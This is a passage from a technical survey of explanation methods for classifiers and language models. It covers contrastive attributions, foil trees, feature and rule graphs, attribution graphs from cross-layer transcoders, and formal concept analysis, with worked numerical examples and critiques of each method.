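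Rebuilding the activations from ten concepts also loses information. The scores explain the margin of the rebuilt activations, so a feature that the concepts don't capture gets no score, even if it determined the real prediction. Visser and colleagues advise caution about the exact sizes, but their deletion tests support the scores' order and signs.

### Finding concepts after the contrast

In *Concept Based Explanations and Class Contrasting*, Herdt and Otero Baguer (2025) contrast the two classes before extracting concepts, rather than after. They train a linear classifier to separate activations that support one class from those that support the other, then extract concepts only from activations on the target class's side. The concepts are therefore specific to that pair of classes.

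The Alaskan malamute and the Siberian husky are similar dog breeds. Explaining each class separately produced two sets of concepts that looked almost the same, mostly noses, eyes and ears. Contrasting malamutes with huskies changed the malamute concepts, and three of the six were now dog feet on grass, grass, and the tops of human heads.

To check the last of these, they inserted a picture of a person into 60 images the model had classified as huskies. The average probability of "husky" fell from 0.38 to 0.27, and the average probability of "malamute" rose from 0.20 to 0.27. A black patch of the same shape had little effect, so covering part of the image doesn't explain the change. But they used only one person, cropped from an image the model had classified as a malamute, so something else in the crop could have contributed.

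### Removing what two classes share

CASE, the method of Williamson and colleagues, removes shared evidence from a heat map by projection instead of subtraction. If $\gamma$ is the gradient of the target's logit with respect to activations inside the network, and $\bar\gamma$ is the average gradient for the classes most often confused with the target, CASE builds its map from

$$\gamma^\perp = \gamma - \frac{\langle \gamma, \bar\gamma \rangle}{\|\bar\gamma\|^2}\, \bar\gamma$$

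Projecting the foil's gradient out of the target's does not attribute the margin between the two classes. Suppose the gradient is (3, 1) for the target and (3, −1) for the foil. Subtraction gives (0, 2), which correctly shows that the first activation affects both classes equally. Projection gives (0.6, 1.8), so some of the shared evidence remains. If the gradients are (4, 2) and (2, 1), subtraction gives (2, 1), but projection leaves nothing, although both activations favour the target. Williamson and colleagues checked 4,774 heat maps for this problem and found none where the remaining gradient was close to zero.

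Of the methods tested, only CASE distinguished the top two classes on all four networks. On one network, VGG-19, it was worse than two of the other methods at finding the pixels that mattered most for the model's confidence. Blacking out the top 5% of pixels lowered the confidence by 0.13 with CASE and by 0.15 with the other two. This is a reasonable trade-off if the aim is to separate two classes, since the pixels that support a class most strongly may also support its rivals.

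Jacovi and colleagues use projection in the opposite way, to keep only what separates the classes. In the last layer, the logits for P and Q are $w_P \cdot h$ and $w_Q \cdot h$, where $h$ is the network's internal representation of the text. Any part of $h$ perpendicular to $u = w_P - w_Q$ adds the same amount to both logits. Projecting $h$ onto $u$ removes that part and leaves the margin between the logits, $u \cdot h$, unchanged.

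To score a word, they mask it and measure the change in $p_P/(p_P + p_Q)$, the target's share of the two classes' combined probability. This share depends only on the margin, which the projection doesn't alter, so the scores would be the same without it. The projection is more useful for other purposes, such as measuring how much of the model's overall behaviour depends on the difference between two classes.

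### Foil trees

van der Waa, Robeer and colleagues (2018), in *Contrastive Explanations with Local Foil Trees*, answer with conditions instead of scores. They gather cases similar to the one in question, label them with the model's own predictions, and train a small decision tree to distinguish the foil from every other class. They then find the leaf that contains the case and the nearest leaf that predicts the foil. The explanation consists of the conditions that lead to the foil's leaf, leaving out those that both leaves share. A rejected loan applicant might learn that approval would require an income above $40,000, and would see nothing about the conditions she already meets.

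Across three small datasets and four types of model, the explanations had 1.33 conditions on average, and the trees agreed well with the models (an average F1 score of 0.93, where 1 is perfect). The datasets had at most 13 features, so this doesn't show that the method works for images or long texts. For some cases in a diabetes dataset, the method found no difference between the target and the foil.

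A foil tree describes what would have to change for the model to predict the foil, while a contrastive attribution divides up the existing margin between target and foil. If we swap target and foil, we train a different tree and may get different features, whereas an attribution computed by subtraction only changes sign.

### Choosing the foil

All these methods need a foil, and the choice of foil can completely change the explanation. Van der Waa and colleagues use the model's second most likely class but admit that the user may have another in mind. It is better to let users choose the foil when they can, since only they know what surprised them.

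CASE takes its foils from a confusion matrix, which counts how often the model labels images of one class as another. For each target, Williamson and colleagues choose the three classes the model most often mistakes it for. Using one, five or ten classes made little difference. The confusion matrix describes the model's usual mistakes, so it can miss the class that competes with the target in an unusual image. It also requires enough data. With 50 test images per class, as in the standard ImageNet validation set, the third most common mistake may have occurred only once or twice.

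We can also fix a feature and look for the foils against which it matters. Jacovi and colleagues tested a model that predicts professions from short biographies, masking names and pronouns in the biographies it had labelled "paralegal". With "attorney" as the foil, this reduced the paralegal share by 10.5 percentage points on average, compared with 1.2 for "accountant" and 0.02 for "composer". In the data, 9% of paralegals and 62% of attorneys were men. The model apparently used gender to tell these two similar jobs apart. A single feature list for "paralegal" could have shown only a general reliance on names and pronouns.

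### Scoring a group of classes

A question can also concern a whole group, such as why the model saw a dog rather than some other animal. The usual score for a group $G$ is the log-sum-exp of its logits:

$$Z_G = \log \sum_{k \in G} e^{f_k}$$

The difference between the scores of two groups is the logarithm of the ratio of their total probabilities. For logits of 2, 1 and 0, the first two classes together have a score of 2.31 and the third has a score of 0, so their probabilities are 0.91 and 0.09.

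Log-sum-exp is not linear, so we can't calculate a group's attributions from the table for single classes. It can also create interactions between features even when each class's logit is additive. Suppose two dog breeds start with logits of 0, one feature adds 4 to the first breed's logit, and another adds 4 to the second's. The group's score is 0.69 with neither feature, 4.02 with one and 4.69 with both. Either feature alone is almost enough to establish that the animal is a dog, as in a logical OR.

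The alternative is to average the logits, as Noé and colleagues do when they compare a class with the geometric mean of several others. The average is linear, so the table is sufficient, but it gives every class in the group the same weight. If the model assigns nearly all its probability to "beagle", the low logits of a hundred other breeds can pull down the average for "dog". Log-sum-exp is better for testing whether the model classifies the animal as a dog of any kind.

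Visser and colleagues used log-sum-exp to check whether their concepts separate individual classes or only broad groups. ImageNet's classes belong to WordNet, a database that arranges words in a hierarchy, in which a beagle is a dog, a carnivore, a mammal and so on. For 12 target classes, they chose foils at increasing distances in the hierarchy and removed the top two contrastive concepts. They then compared the change in the margin between the two classes with the change in the margin between a broader group and everything outside it:

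$$\text{specificity} = \frac{\text{change between classes}}{\text{change between classes} + \text{change between groups}}$$

For beagle and foxhound, specificity was low when the broader group was dogs or carnivores, meaning that removing the concepts also removed general evidence for a dog. Specificity tended to rise with more distant foils and broader groups, and this pattern held across the 12 targets.

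Part of the pattern would appear even if the concepts were almost entirely general evidence for dogs. Suppose the removed concepts add 5 to the logit for "beagle", 4 to the logit for every other dog and nothing to any other class. Removing them changes the margin between beagle and foxhound by 1 and the margin between dogs and everything else by 4 to 5, so specificity is about 0.2. If the foil is an airliner instead of a foxhound, the margin between beagle and the foil changes by 5 and specificity is at least 0.5. The concepts are the same in both cases, so the higher score doesn't mean they are more specific to the pair.

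### Groups that reflect the model's own confusions

WordNet groups classes by meaning, but a classifier may confuse classes for other reasons. Xie and colleagues instead group classes by the model's behaviour. They run the model on its training images, list the top classes for each image, and cluster the classes that often appear in the same list. "Screwdriver" and "syringe" are far apart in WordNet but close together in this grouping because they look alike. "Mouse" and "computer keyboard" also form a cluster, because they often appear in the same photograph.

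The explanation then has two stages. For one photograph, the top five classes were cello, acoustic guitar, banjo, violin and electric guitar, which formed a cluster of bowed instruments and a cluster of plucked ones. The first stage subtracted one cluster's heat map from the other's, using log-sum-exp for the cluster scores, and showed that the clusters referred to different objects on opposite sides of the picture. The second stage compared classes within each cluster. The bottom of the instrument's body supported "cello" over "violin", while the middle of the strings supported "violin". Contrasting "cello" with all four rivals at once would have mixed up the question of which object the label refers to with the question of what that object is.

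Some classifiers are built to make decisions in stages. HiClass, a software package for such models, can train a separate classifier at each branching point of a hierarchy. HiClass' *Hierarchical Explainability* shows how to compute SHAP values for each classifier, using an invented dataset of platypus diseases. If the prediction is "respiratory" and then "cold", the user can select the two classifiers along that path. The first classifier's SHAP values explain why the model predicted a respiratory disease rather than a gastrointestinal one or an allergy, and the second's explain why it predicted a cold rather than Covid. A symptom such as a cough might matter a great deal for the first choice and hardly at all for the second.

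We can divide up an ordinary classifier's prediction in the same way, because the probability of a class is the probability of its group times its probability within the group:

$$\log p_c = \log P(G) + \log P(c \mid G)$$

Because Shapley values are linear, a feature's values for the two terms add up to its value for $\log p_c$. The division works for any grouping of the classes, so users can choose one that fits their question without retraining the model. But if the model has put the case in the wrong group, the Shapley values for the second term explain a choice among classes that are all wrong.

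## Graphs of features, rules and classes

A table of 190 interaction scores, one for each pair of 20 features, is hard to take in. A graph can show the same scores, with a node for each feature and an edge between features that interact. Researchers draw similar graphs for other relations, such as two features appearing in the same rule or one part of a network activating another, so the reader needs to know what an edge stands for.

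### Drawing interaction scores

In the simplest graph, the size of a node shows a feature's own effect, the thickness of an edge shows the strength of the interaction between two features, and colours show whether each is positive or negative. The sickness score becomes two nodes of 5 joined by an edge of −8. *Feature graphs for interpretable unsupervised tree ensembles* (Sirocchi, Urschler and Pfeifer, 2024) describes an earlier network of this kind by Ruaud and colleagues, which shows single and pairwise effects in models built from decision trees.

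Such a graph makes it easy to spot a feature that interacts with many others, or a group of features that interact only among themselves, but it contains no more information than the scores. For example, when all three features equal 1, order-2 Shapley–Taylor gives each pair a score of 1 and each single feature a score of 0 for both $x_1x_2 + x_1x_3 + x_2x_3$ and $3x_1x_2x_3$. Both graphs are therefore triangles with equal edges, yet removing one feature lowers the output from 3 to 1 in the first model and from 3 to 0 in the second.

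A hypergraph can show the difference because each hyperedge can join any number of nodes. We can draw hyperedges as outlines around groups of nodes. The first model has three outlines around pairs, and the second has one around all three features. The bank's model needs only one outline around its four checks, whereas a 2-SII graph would have six positive edges and four negative nodes. However, ten features can form 1,013 groups of two or more, and even a few overlapping outlines are hard to follow.

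A tree joins features into larger and larger groups, and each join can show the interaction between its two parts. Twenty features need only 19 joins. Trees suit phrases such as "not very good", where "very" modifies "good" before "not" reverses the result. But the groups in a tree can't partly overlap. If income interacts with debt and debt interacts with age, the tree can join only one of these pairs first. The other interaction then appears between a pair and a single feature, and the reader can't tell which member of the pair is responsible.

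### Arrows, thresholds and layout

An undirected edge can't show one-way redundancy, so Masoomi and colleagues draw their directional scores as arrows. An arrow from $i$ to $j$ means that $j$ still has influence when $i$ is present, and a missing arrow means that it doesn't.

In Masoomi and colleagues' graph for "The movie is the worst; surprisingly awful", "The" and "movie" have only outgoing arrows, so they have no influence. "Worst" and "awful" have only incoming arrows, which means that every other word loses its influence when either is present. Few words in a larger graph will have only incoming arrows, so they suggest ranking words with PageRank, an algorithm developed for ranking web pages.

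Much of the information in this graph is in the missing arrows. If software hides weak arrows to make the picture clearer, a feature with a small influence will look redundant. In an ordinary interaction graph, hiding weak edges can instead make a feature look independent. For example, if a feature interacts with ten others with a score of 0.1 each, and the software hides edges below 0.15, the feature appears isolated even though its interactions add up to 1. The caption should give the threshold and the total weight of the hidden edges.

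Layout can also mislead. Many drawing programs pull linked nodes together, but the scores don't determine where each node goes, so two features may be close together on the page only because there was room.

### From rules to a feature graph

Some classifiers consist of rules, such as "if income is low and debt is high, the borrower will default". Each rule is easy to read, but a model may have hundreds. Sirocchi and Verda (2025), in *Enhancing interpretability of rule-based classifiers through feature graphs*, summarise the rules as a graph of features. They start with three layers of nodes, linking features to the rules that use them and rules to the classes they predict. They then remove the middle layer:

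1. Weight each rule. Its covering is the share of cases in the predicted class that satisfy the rule, and its error is the share of all other cases that do. The weight of rule $k$ is $q_k = \text{covering} \times (1 - \text{error})$.
2. Weight each feature in each rule. Remove the conditions on feature $i$ from rule $k$ and see how much the error rises. The weight $p_{ki}$ is this increase times the rule's covering.
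3. Combine the rules. For features $i$ and $j$, the product $p_{ki}\,p_{kj}\,q_k$ is their joint relevance in rule $k$, and the edge between them is

$$a_{ij} = 1 - \prod_k \bigl(1 - p_{ki}\,p_{kj}\,q_k\bigr)$$

4. Rescale all the entries of the matrix so that they add up to 100.

If two features have a joint relevance of 0.1 in one rule and 0.2 in another, the weight of their edge before rescaling is $1 - 0.9 \times 0.8 = 0.28$, compared with 0.30 if the two numbers were added. The formula gives more weight to a pair whose relevance is concentrated in one rule. A single rule with a joint relevance of 0.3 gives 0.3, while two rules with 0.15 each give about 0.28. When the joint relevances are small, the result is close to their sum.

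The formula also applies when $i = j$, which gives each feature an edge to itself. Without these self-edges, a feature that appears alone in a rule would be missing from the graph. A feature's overall importance is the sum of its row in the matrix, including its self-edge.

Suppose our data contain 100 borrowers who defaulted and 100 who repaid. Both conditions of the rule about income and debt hold for 60 of the defaulters and 10 of the others, so its covering is 0.6, its error is 0.1 and its weight is 0.54. Without the income condition, 40 of those who repaid would satisfy the rule, so income gets a weight of (0.4 − 0.1) × 0.6 = 0.18. Without the debt condition, 30 would, so debt gets 0.12. If this is the only rule, the rescaled matrix is:

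| | Income | Debt | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 36 | 24 | 60 |
| Debt | 24 | 16 | 40 |

A large self-edge doesn't show that a feature works alone, although Sirocchi and Verda describe self-edges as a feature's individual contribution. More than half of the weight here is on self-edges, even though the rule applies only when both conditions hold. Self-edges get more than half of the weight in any single rule with two features, unless the two features have equal weights, in which case they get exactly half. Sirocchi and Verda's drawings leave out the self-edges but include them in the size of the nodes, which makes it even harder to see where a feature's importance comes from.

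### Shared rules and interactions

To test the graphs, Sirocchi and Verda generated datasets with 2,000 cases and eight features, of which two to six were relevant. In the "independent" datasets, a case was positive if at least one relevant feature fell within a set interval. In the "combined" datasets, it was positive if most of the relevant features exceeded a threshold. They trained decision trees and turned each path through a tree into a rule.

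The graphs had mostly self-edges for datasets with independent features and much stronger edges between features for datasets with combined features. Gini importance, which measures how well a tree's splits on a feature separate the classes, identified the relevant features but didn't distinguish between the two types of dataset.

This is an advantage over a list, but "independent" has an unusual meaning here. An edge in this graph means that the same rules rely on both features, which is different from a departure from additivity. If a case is positive when any one of several conditions holds, the labeling rule is a logical OR, and its features have non-zero interaction scores. The graph still has weak edges, because a single condition is enough to justify a positive prediction. Conversely, if a bank approves applicants when $x_1 + x_2$ exceeds 1, the score is additive, but a decision tree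 can only approximate the boundary with rules that test both features, and these rules produce an edge.

Sirocchi, Urschler and Pfeifer build graphs from random forests that group unlabelled cases. They draw an arrow from one feature to another when a tree tests the second immediately after the first. Here too, an arrow shows the order of the tests and not necessarily an interaction, because trees test features one after another even when the features' effects are additive.

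Sirocchi and Verda also compared their importance scores with three alternatives on 15 public datasets by training decision trees on the five features that each method ranked highest. Counting ties, their method gave the best accuracy on seven datasets, compared with nine for permutation importance (the loss of accuracy when a feature's values are shuffled), two for Gini importance and none for SHAP. On 11 of the 15, the best method beat the next by less than one percentage point. Their ranking was also the most stable across different splits of the data on eight datasets, including one tie. These results support using the graph's importance scores to rank features, but they don't test its edges, because the comparison first reduces each graph to a list.

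### Graphs for each class

Sirocchi and Verda make a graph for one class using only the rules that predict that class. They tried this on 106 breast tissue samples, each with nine electrical measurements. They trained both a decision tree and a logic learning machine, which learns a set of rules directly.

| Tissue | Main features in the class graph |
|---|---|
| Adipose | Length of the spectral curve, with no links to other features |
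| Carcinoma | Phase angle at 500 kHz, linked to other impedance measurements |
| Glandular | Impedance distance linked to the maximum of the spectrum |
| Connective | Impedivity, alone in one model and linked to curve length in the other |
| Fibroadenoma, mastopathy | Nearly all features, with many links |

Fibroadenoma and mastopathy are difficult to tell apart even under a microscope, so it makes sense that their rules use many measurements. A single overall graph would have hidden how simple the rules for adipose tissue are. But with about 18 samples per class on average, some of the links may be due to chance, and several differ between the two models. The class graphs also don't show how one particular class differs from another. For example, the rules for fibroadenoma separate it from all five other tissues at once, so its graph can't show which measurements distinguish it from mastopathy.

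We can compare two graphs by subtracting their matrices, squaring the differences, adding them up and taking the square root:

$$d(A, B) = \sqrt{\sum_{i,j} (A_{ij} - B_{ij})^2}$$

Suppose a second lender has one rule for income and another for debt, and the two are equally relevant. Its matrix has 50 on each self-edge and 0 elsewhere. The distance between this matrix and the first lender's is $\sqrt{14^2 + 24^2 + 24^2 + 34^2}$, or about 50.

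Sirocchi and Verda used this distance to compare four models of diabetes. All four relied most on glucose. The closest pair was a decision tree and a neural network, which both linked glucose strongly to age and body-mass index. However, the researchers extracted the network's rules with CART, an algorithm that builds decision trees, which may partly explain the similarity.

The distance can also be zero when the rules are opposites. If a model predicts diabetes when glucose is above some level and no diabetes otherwise, each class's graph has a single self-edge of 100 for glucose. The graphs are identical because they record which features a class's rules use, but not which values they require. To see how the two classes differ, we have to look at the rules.

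### Relational Local Explanations

Images and texts don't come with rules, but their parts have positions. Borisov and Kasneci (2022), in *Relational Local Explanations*, use these positions to score pairs of words or image patches:

1. Cut the input into words or square patches.
2. Shuffle the pieces at random, with replacement, so some appear more than once and others drop out.
3. Record which pieces are neighbours in the shuffled version as edges of a graph, and run the model on it.
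4. Repeat this 2,000 times for a text or 5,000 times for an image.
5. Fit a sparse linear regression that predicts the model's output from the edges. The coefficient of each edge is the score of that pair.

A piece's own score is the average of its pair scores. In the sentence "I do not like their customer support", the method gave strongly negative scores to the pairs "not" and "support", and "do" and "not". Integrated Hessians instead gave the most negative score to "like" and "their", which is harder to interpret.

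These scores partly reflect the joint presence of two pieces, as an interaction score does, because pieces can be neighbours only if both are present. They also reflect whether the model responds to the pieces being side by side. Borisov and Kasneci argue that shuffling is gentler than masking because every patch keeps its local detail. But a scrambled photograph is also unlike the images the model was trained on, and moving "not" can change what a sentence means.

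On 50 ImageNet photographs, they removed image regions in order of importance and measured how fast the score of the correct class fell. Higher results are better:

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Relational Local Explanations | 0.434 |
| LIME | 0.421 |
| SHAP | 0.368 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.211 |
| Random order | 0.179 |

The lead over LIME is tiny compared with the standard deviation of the scores between images, which was about 0.2. The test uses only the scores of single patches, so it provides no evidence that the pair scores are right. Borisov and Kasneci acknowledge that no good measure for pair scores exists. The method handles only pairs and doesn't work on tables. For images, it can handle up to about 49 patches, which form 1,176 pairs.

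### Attribution graphs inside a language model

In all the graphs so far, the nodes are parts of the input. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) instead graphs the steps a language model takes between its input and its next word. Most nodes in these graphs are internal features, units inside the network that often respond to something recognisable, such as mentions of Texas.

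Each neuron in a language model usually responds to several unrelated things. Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic therefore train a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the parts of the model that process information at each position in the text. The transcoder has millions of features, but only around a hundred are active at any one position. Each feature reads from one layer of the model and can write to all later ones.

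For a given prompt, the graph has nodes for the active internal features, the words or word fragments of the prompt, the possible next words, and the transcoder's errors. The edge from a source $s$ to a target $t$ is the activation of the source times the weight of the connection, and a feature's total input is the sum of its incoming edges:

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}, \qquad h_t = \sum_s A_{s \to t}$$

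The weights include every direct route through the model but exclude routes through other internal features, which have their own edges. To make the sum exact, Ameisen and colleagues freeze the model's attention (which earlier words each position draws on).

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024. The model completed "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to activate a group that promotes the word "Austin". A more direct path also leads from Dallas to Austin, so the model seems to use a shortcut alongside the two-step reasoning.

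An edge here represents influence passed along a path, not an interaction between inputs, and the words of the prompt never have edges between them. Suppose two sources each send 1 to an internal feature, which passes on its total input only if the total exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, the feature passes on 1 when one source is active and 2 when both are, so the effects are additive. With a threshold of 1.5, it passes on nothing unless both are active, as in a logical AND. The graph shows two incoming edges of 1 in either case. To find out whether Texas and "capital" are both necessary, we have to switch them off and see how the output changes.

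### How much of the model the graphs cover

If the transcoder replaces the parts it imitates, its errors build up from layer to layer. In an 18-layer test model, the largest transcoder, with 10 million features, matched the original model's most likely next word on 50% of prompts. This was a fairly hard test, because Ameisen and colleagues used only prompts where the original model was right but less than 80% confident. Goodfire's *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* reports a similar figure of 59% for its best transcoder.

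The graph for a single prompt reproduces the model's output exactly. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that this is because the error nodes add back whatever the transcoder misses, so the exact match is not evidence that the graph explains the model. How well it explains the model depends on how much of the influence passes through error nodes, which nobody can interpret.

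Ameisen and colleagues use two scores to measure how much of a prediction a graph explains without relying on error nodes. Suppose the predicted word gets 80% of its input from an internal feature and 20% from an error node, while that feature gets half its input from the prompt and half from another error node. The replacement score is the share of influence on the prediction that traces back to the prompt, which is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. The completeness score gives partial credit by averaging the share of each node's input that doesn't come from error nodes, weighted by the node's influence on the prediction. With weights of 1 for the predicted word and 0.8 for the feature, it is (1 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.5) / 1.8, or about 0.67.

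In *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026), the best of several types of transcoder averaged a replacement score of 0.617 and a completeness score of 0.902 over 100 prompts. So most of the input to important nodes was accounted for, but about 38% of the influence on the prediction couldn't be traced back to the prompt. Both scores ignore the signs of the edges, so two paths that cancel each other out count as strong influences.

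Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so researchers remove the nodes and edges with the least influence. Ameisen and colleagues show how much this costs for one prompt:

| Pruning threshold | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

Researchers then group similar nodes by hand and draw a diagram with perhaps a dozen boxes. *Circuit Tracing* gives no completeness score for these diagrams because they leave out necessary but dull parts, such as features that recognise a maths problem. People also make the final selection in *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), which extends the method to models that take images. So the diagrams most readers see depend on human judgement as well as the computed edges.

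### How researchers check the graphs

The transcoder might produce the right output in a different way from the original model. Researchers therefore change internal features in the original model and compare the effects with the graph's predictions. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened but the features for naming a capital hardly changed. When they replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento".

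In another test, Claude 3.5 Haiku computed 36 + 59. The graph had separate paths for the last digit and for the approximate size of the sum. Suppressing the features for a number ending in 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98, which has the wrong last digit but is about the right size. This supports the idea of two paths, although the 8 could not have been predicted from the graph.

These are selected examples, but Ameisen and colleagues also tested the edges more broadly. They switched off internal features one at a time and measured the effects on later features. These effects had a correlation of 0.72 with the influence predicted by the graph. Changes made in the original model and in its replacement had similar effects one layer later (a cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the differences grew considerably over further layers, so the graphs are more reliable for short paths than for long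 ones.

Some of the agreement between the graph and these experiments is automatic, because the researchers hold part of the model fixed up to a chosen layer, which guarantees that direct effects before that layer match the graph. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in the model's output. They found the graphs satisfying for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and present mostly successes. Anthropic has since experimented with attribution graphs, among other methods, in its alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4.6.

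### Explaining attention with pairs of features

Freezing attention can leave the most important step out of the graph. The model completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The original graph shows that the earlier "Sally" led to this prediction, but not why the model attended to it.

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, fill this gap by splitting up the attention score, which determines how strongly one position draws on another. Apart from constant and error terms, the score is a sum over pairs of internal features:

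$$\text{score} = \sum_{i,j} a_i\, b_j\, m_{ij}$$

Here $a_i$ is the activation of feature $i$ at the query position, $b_j$ is the activation of feature $j$ at the key position, and $m_{ij}$ is a weight fixed by the model. Each term is a product, so it is zero if either feature is inactive. The terms are therefore interactions between two features, unlike the edges of the original graphs, although the features are internal to the model.

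For the second "Aunt", the important terms involved features at "Sally" that respond to the names of aunts and uncles. When Kamath and colleagues suppressed these features in the relevant attention heads, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted other typical names for aunts. The method still doesn't fully explain attention. A position can receive the most attention because its own score is high or because other positions' scores are low, and researchers have to look for the second kind of reason by hand.

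### What the edges add to a list of internal features

The edges can also help identify what a node does. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes two features in a model that both respond to the word "green" and promote similar words. When the researchers asked the model for the colour of grass, suppressing the first feature changed the answer to "red", while suppressing the second had no effect. The second feature's outgoing connections led mostly to features for the numerical colour codes used on web pages. When the researchers asked for the code for green, suppressing the second feature changed the answer to the code for blue.

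Anthropic researchers then assembled ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. Only one feature in each group affected the answer to a given prompt, and Claude Opus 4.7 tried to rank that feature first. On a scale where 0 is perfect and random guessing gives 0.5, it scored 0.457 when it saw only texts that activate each feature, and 0.381 when it also saw the feature's strongest outgoing connections. Adding the words that each feature promotes lowered the score to 0.355. Anthropic presents these results as preliminary, and they cover only ten groups. They suggest that connections contain useful information that descriptions of single features lack, but also that the model was still far from picking the right feature reliably.

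## Rules and concept lattices

A rule links a combination of conditions to a class. Rules can distinguish an AND model from an OR model even when their ranked lists are identical, because the AND needs one rule with two conditions and the OR needs two rules with one condition each. The graphs that Sirocchi and Verda build from large rule sets blur this distinction, so formats that preserve the logic are worth examining.

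### Sufficient reasons and minimal changes

A sufficient reason is a minimal set of the input's feature values that guarantees the prediction, whatever values the other features take. A contrastive explanation, in the logical sense, is a minimal set of changes that leads to another class. Contrastive attribution doesn't identify these changes.

Suppose a lender rejects an applicant with low income and high debt. If the lender rejects only people with both problems, the two together form the only sufficient reason, and fixing either one is enough to avoid rejection. If the lender rejects anyone with at least one, each is a sufficient reason by itself, and the applicant has to fix both.

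Zhang and Darwiche (2026), in *Scaling the Explanation of Multi-Class Bayesian Network Classifiers*, give the example of a classifier that distinguishes types 0, 1 and 2 of a disease by a CT scan (positive or negative), heart rate and blood pressure (each low, normal or high). It assigns type 2 to a patient with high blood pressure, a positive scan and a normal heart rate. This decision has two sufficient reasons: high blood pressure with a normal heart rate, and high blood pressure with a positive scan.

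The first of these is stricter than it needs to be, because a high heart rate would lead to the same diagnosis as a normal one. Zhang and Darwiche therefore also compute general reasons, which allow a range of values. They find that any patient whose blood pressure is not normal and whose heart rate is not low would get the same diagnosis.

The minimal changes depend on the class we want to reach:

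| Goal | Minimal changes |
|---|---|
| Any type except 2 | Normal blood pressure |
| | Negative scan and low heart rate |
| Type 0 | Negative scan and low heart rate |
| | Negative scan and normal blood pressure |
| | Low heart rate and low or normal blood pressure |

If only the patient's blood pressure became normal, the diagnosis would change to type 1. This change therefore explains why the diagnosis is type 2, but not why it is type 2 rather than type 0. To find changes that lead to type 0, Zhang and Darwiche group types 1 and 2 into a single class, "not type 0", and look for the minimal changes that take the patient out of it.

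### Computing exact reasons

These answers come with a guarantee because the method works from a complete description of the model. A Bayesian network classifier represents the probabilistic relations between the class and the features, and predicts the most probable class. Zhang and Darwiche convert it into one logical formula per class, each true for exactly the inputs that the model assigns to that class. Their algorithm sets a few features at a time and checks whether the remaining ones could change the outcome. If they can't, it skips their combinations.

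One of their networks has 22 two-valued features and so 4,194,304 possible inputs. The formula for one class covers 1,719,892 of these inputs with a circuit of 2,453 nodes. The new algorithm built this circuit in 30 seconds, while an earlier algorithm took almost seven hours. On a benchmark of 554 problems with 13 to 30 features, the new algorithm solved 492 within the limit of four hours per problem, and the earlier one solved 166.

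All the benchmark problems have two classes, because the earlier algorithm can't handle more. The disease example is the paper's only demonstration with several classes, and it has just 18 possible inputs, so we don't know how well the method scales as classes are added. Thirty features is also far fewer than the words in a typical film review.

A compact formula doesn't always give a short explanation either. If eleven people all vote for a proposal that needs a simple majority, any six of them form a sufficient reason, and there are 462 such groups. A sufficient reason must also hold for combinations of feature values that can't occur, such as a 35-year-old in the oldest life stage, so it may include conditions that matter only for those cases.

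### Formal concept analysis

Rules for one class still leave the reader to work out how that class relates to the others. Formal concept analysis shows many classes together. Vargas-García and Wachtel (2024), in *FCA Using the Concept Explorer in 2024*, trace it to a research group that Rudolf Wille led in Darmstadt around 1980. It starts from a table of yes/no entries:

| | Fur | Floppy ears | Whiskers | Wheels |
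|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beagle | yes | yes | | |
| Foxhound | yes | yes | | |
| Tabby | yes | | yes | |
| Truck | | | | yes |

For a set of classes $A$, let $A'$ be the set of features that all of them have. For a set of features $B$, let $B'$ be the set of classes that have all of those features. A formal concept is a pair $(A, B)$ with

$$A' = B \quad \text{and} \quad B' = A$$

In other words, it is a block of "yes" entries that we can't extend by another row or column, once we allow ourselves to reorder the table. (This differs from the visual concepts that other methods extract from images, which are single features.) The two dogs and "floppy ears" don't form a formal concept, because both dogs also have fur. Adding fur completes the block. The table has six formal concepts:

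| Formal concept | Classes | Features | Directly above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | all four | none | |
| Fur | beagle, foxhound, tabby | fur | top |
| Dogs | beagle, foxhound | fur, floppy ears | fur |
| Tabby | tabby | fur, whiskers | fur |
| Truck | truck | wheels | top |
| Bottom | none | all four | dogs, tabby, truck |

A concept lattice is a diagram of these concepts, with a line from each one to those directly above it. Moving down the diagram adds features and removes classes.

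To compare two classes, we start at the lowest concept that contains each one and follow the paths up until they meet. The paths from beagle and tabby meet at "fur", the feature they share. Floppy ears and whiskers appear below that point, so they separate the two. The paths from beagle and truck meet only at the top, so these classes share no features. The two dogs are in the same concept, so no feature in the table separates them. The diagram shows the shared and separating features for all six pairs of classes, and we can rebuild the table from it.

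A lattice can also show groups that partly overlap, which a tree can't. In a table of nine planets (counting Pluto), Vargas-García and Wachtel point out the formal concept containing Earth, Mars and Pluto, which are small and have a moon. This concept lies below both "small" and "has a moon", although neither of those groups contains the other.

The lattice also gives us rules between features, called implications. In our table, every class with whiskers has fur. Only the tabby supports this rule, and adding a hairless cat would break it. The software that Vargas-García and Wachtel describe shows how many rows support each implication, which helps readers spot such weak rules.

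### What a yes/no table throws away

A classifier produces scores, so someone has to decide which count as "yes". One way is to average each feature's attribution for each class and count the averages above a threshold as "yes".

Suppose floppy ears add 3 to the logit for "beagle" and 1.2 to the logit for "foxhound". With a threshold of 1, the lattice assigns floppy ears to both dogs and can't separate them, even though they add 1.8 more to the beagle's logit. If we keep the same model but raise the threshold to 2, the lattice assigns floppy ears only to the beagle. The foxhound then moves up to the "fur" concept, which separates the two dogs.

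The table also omits evidence against a class. If whiskers lower the logit for "beagle" by 2 and have no effect on "truck", both entries are empty. Separate columns for "counts in favour" and "counts against", or for several levels of strength, would keep more of this information but make the lattice larger.

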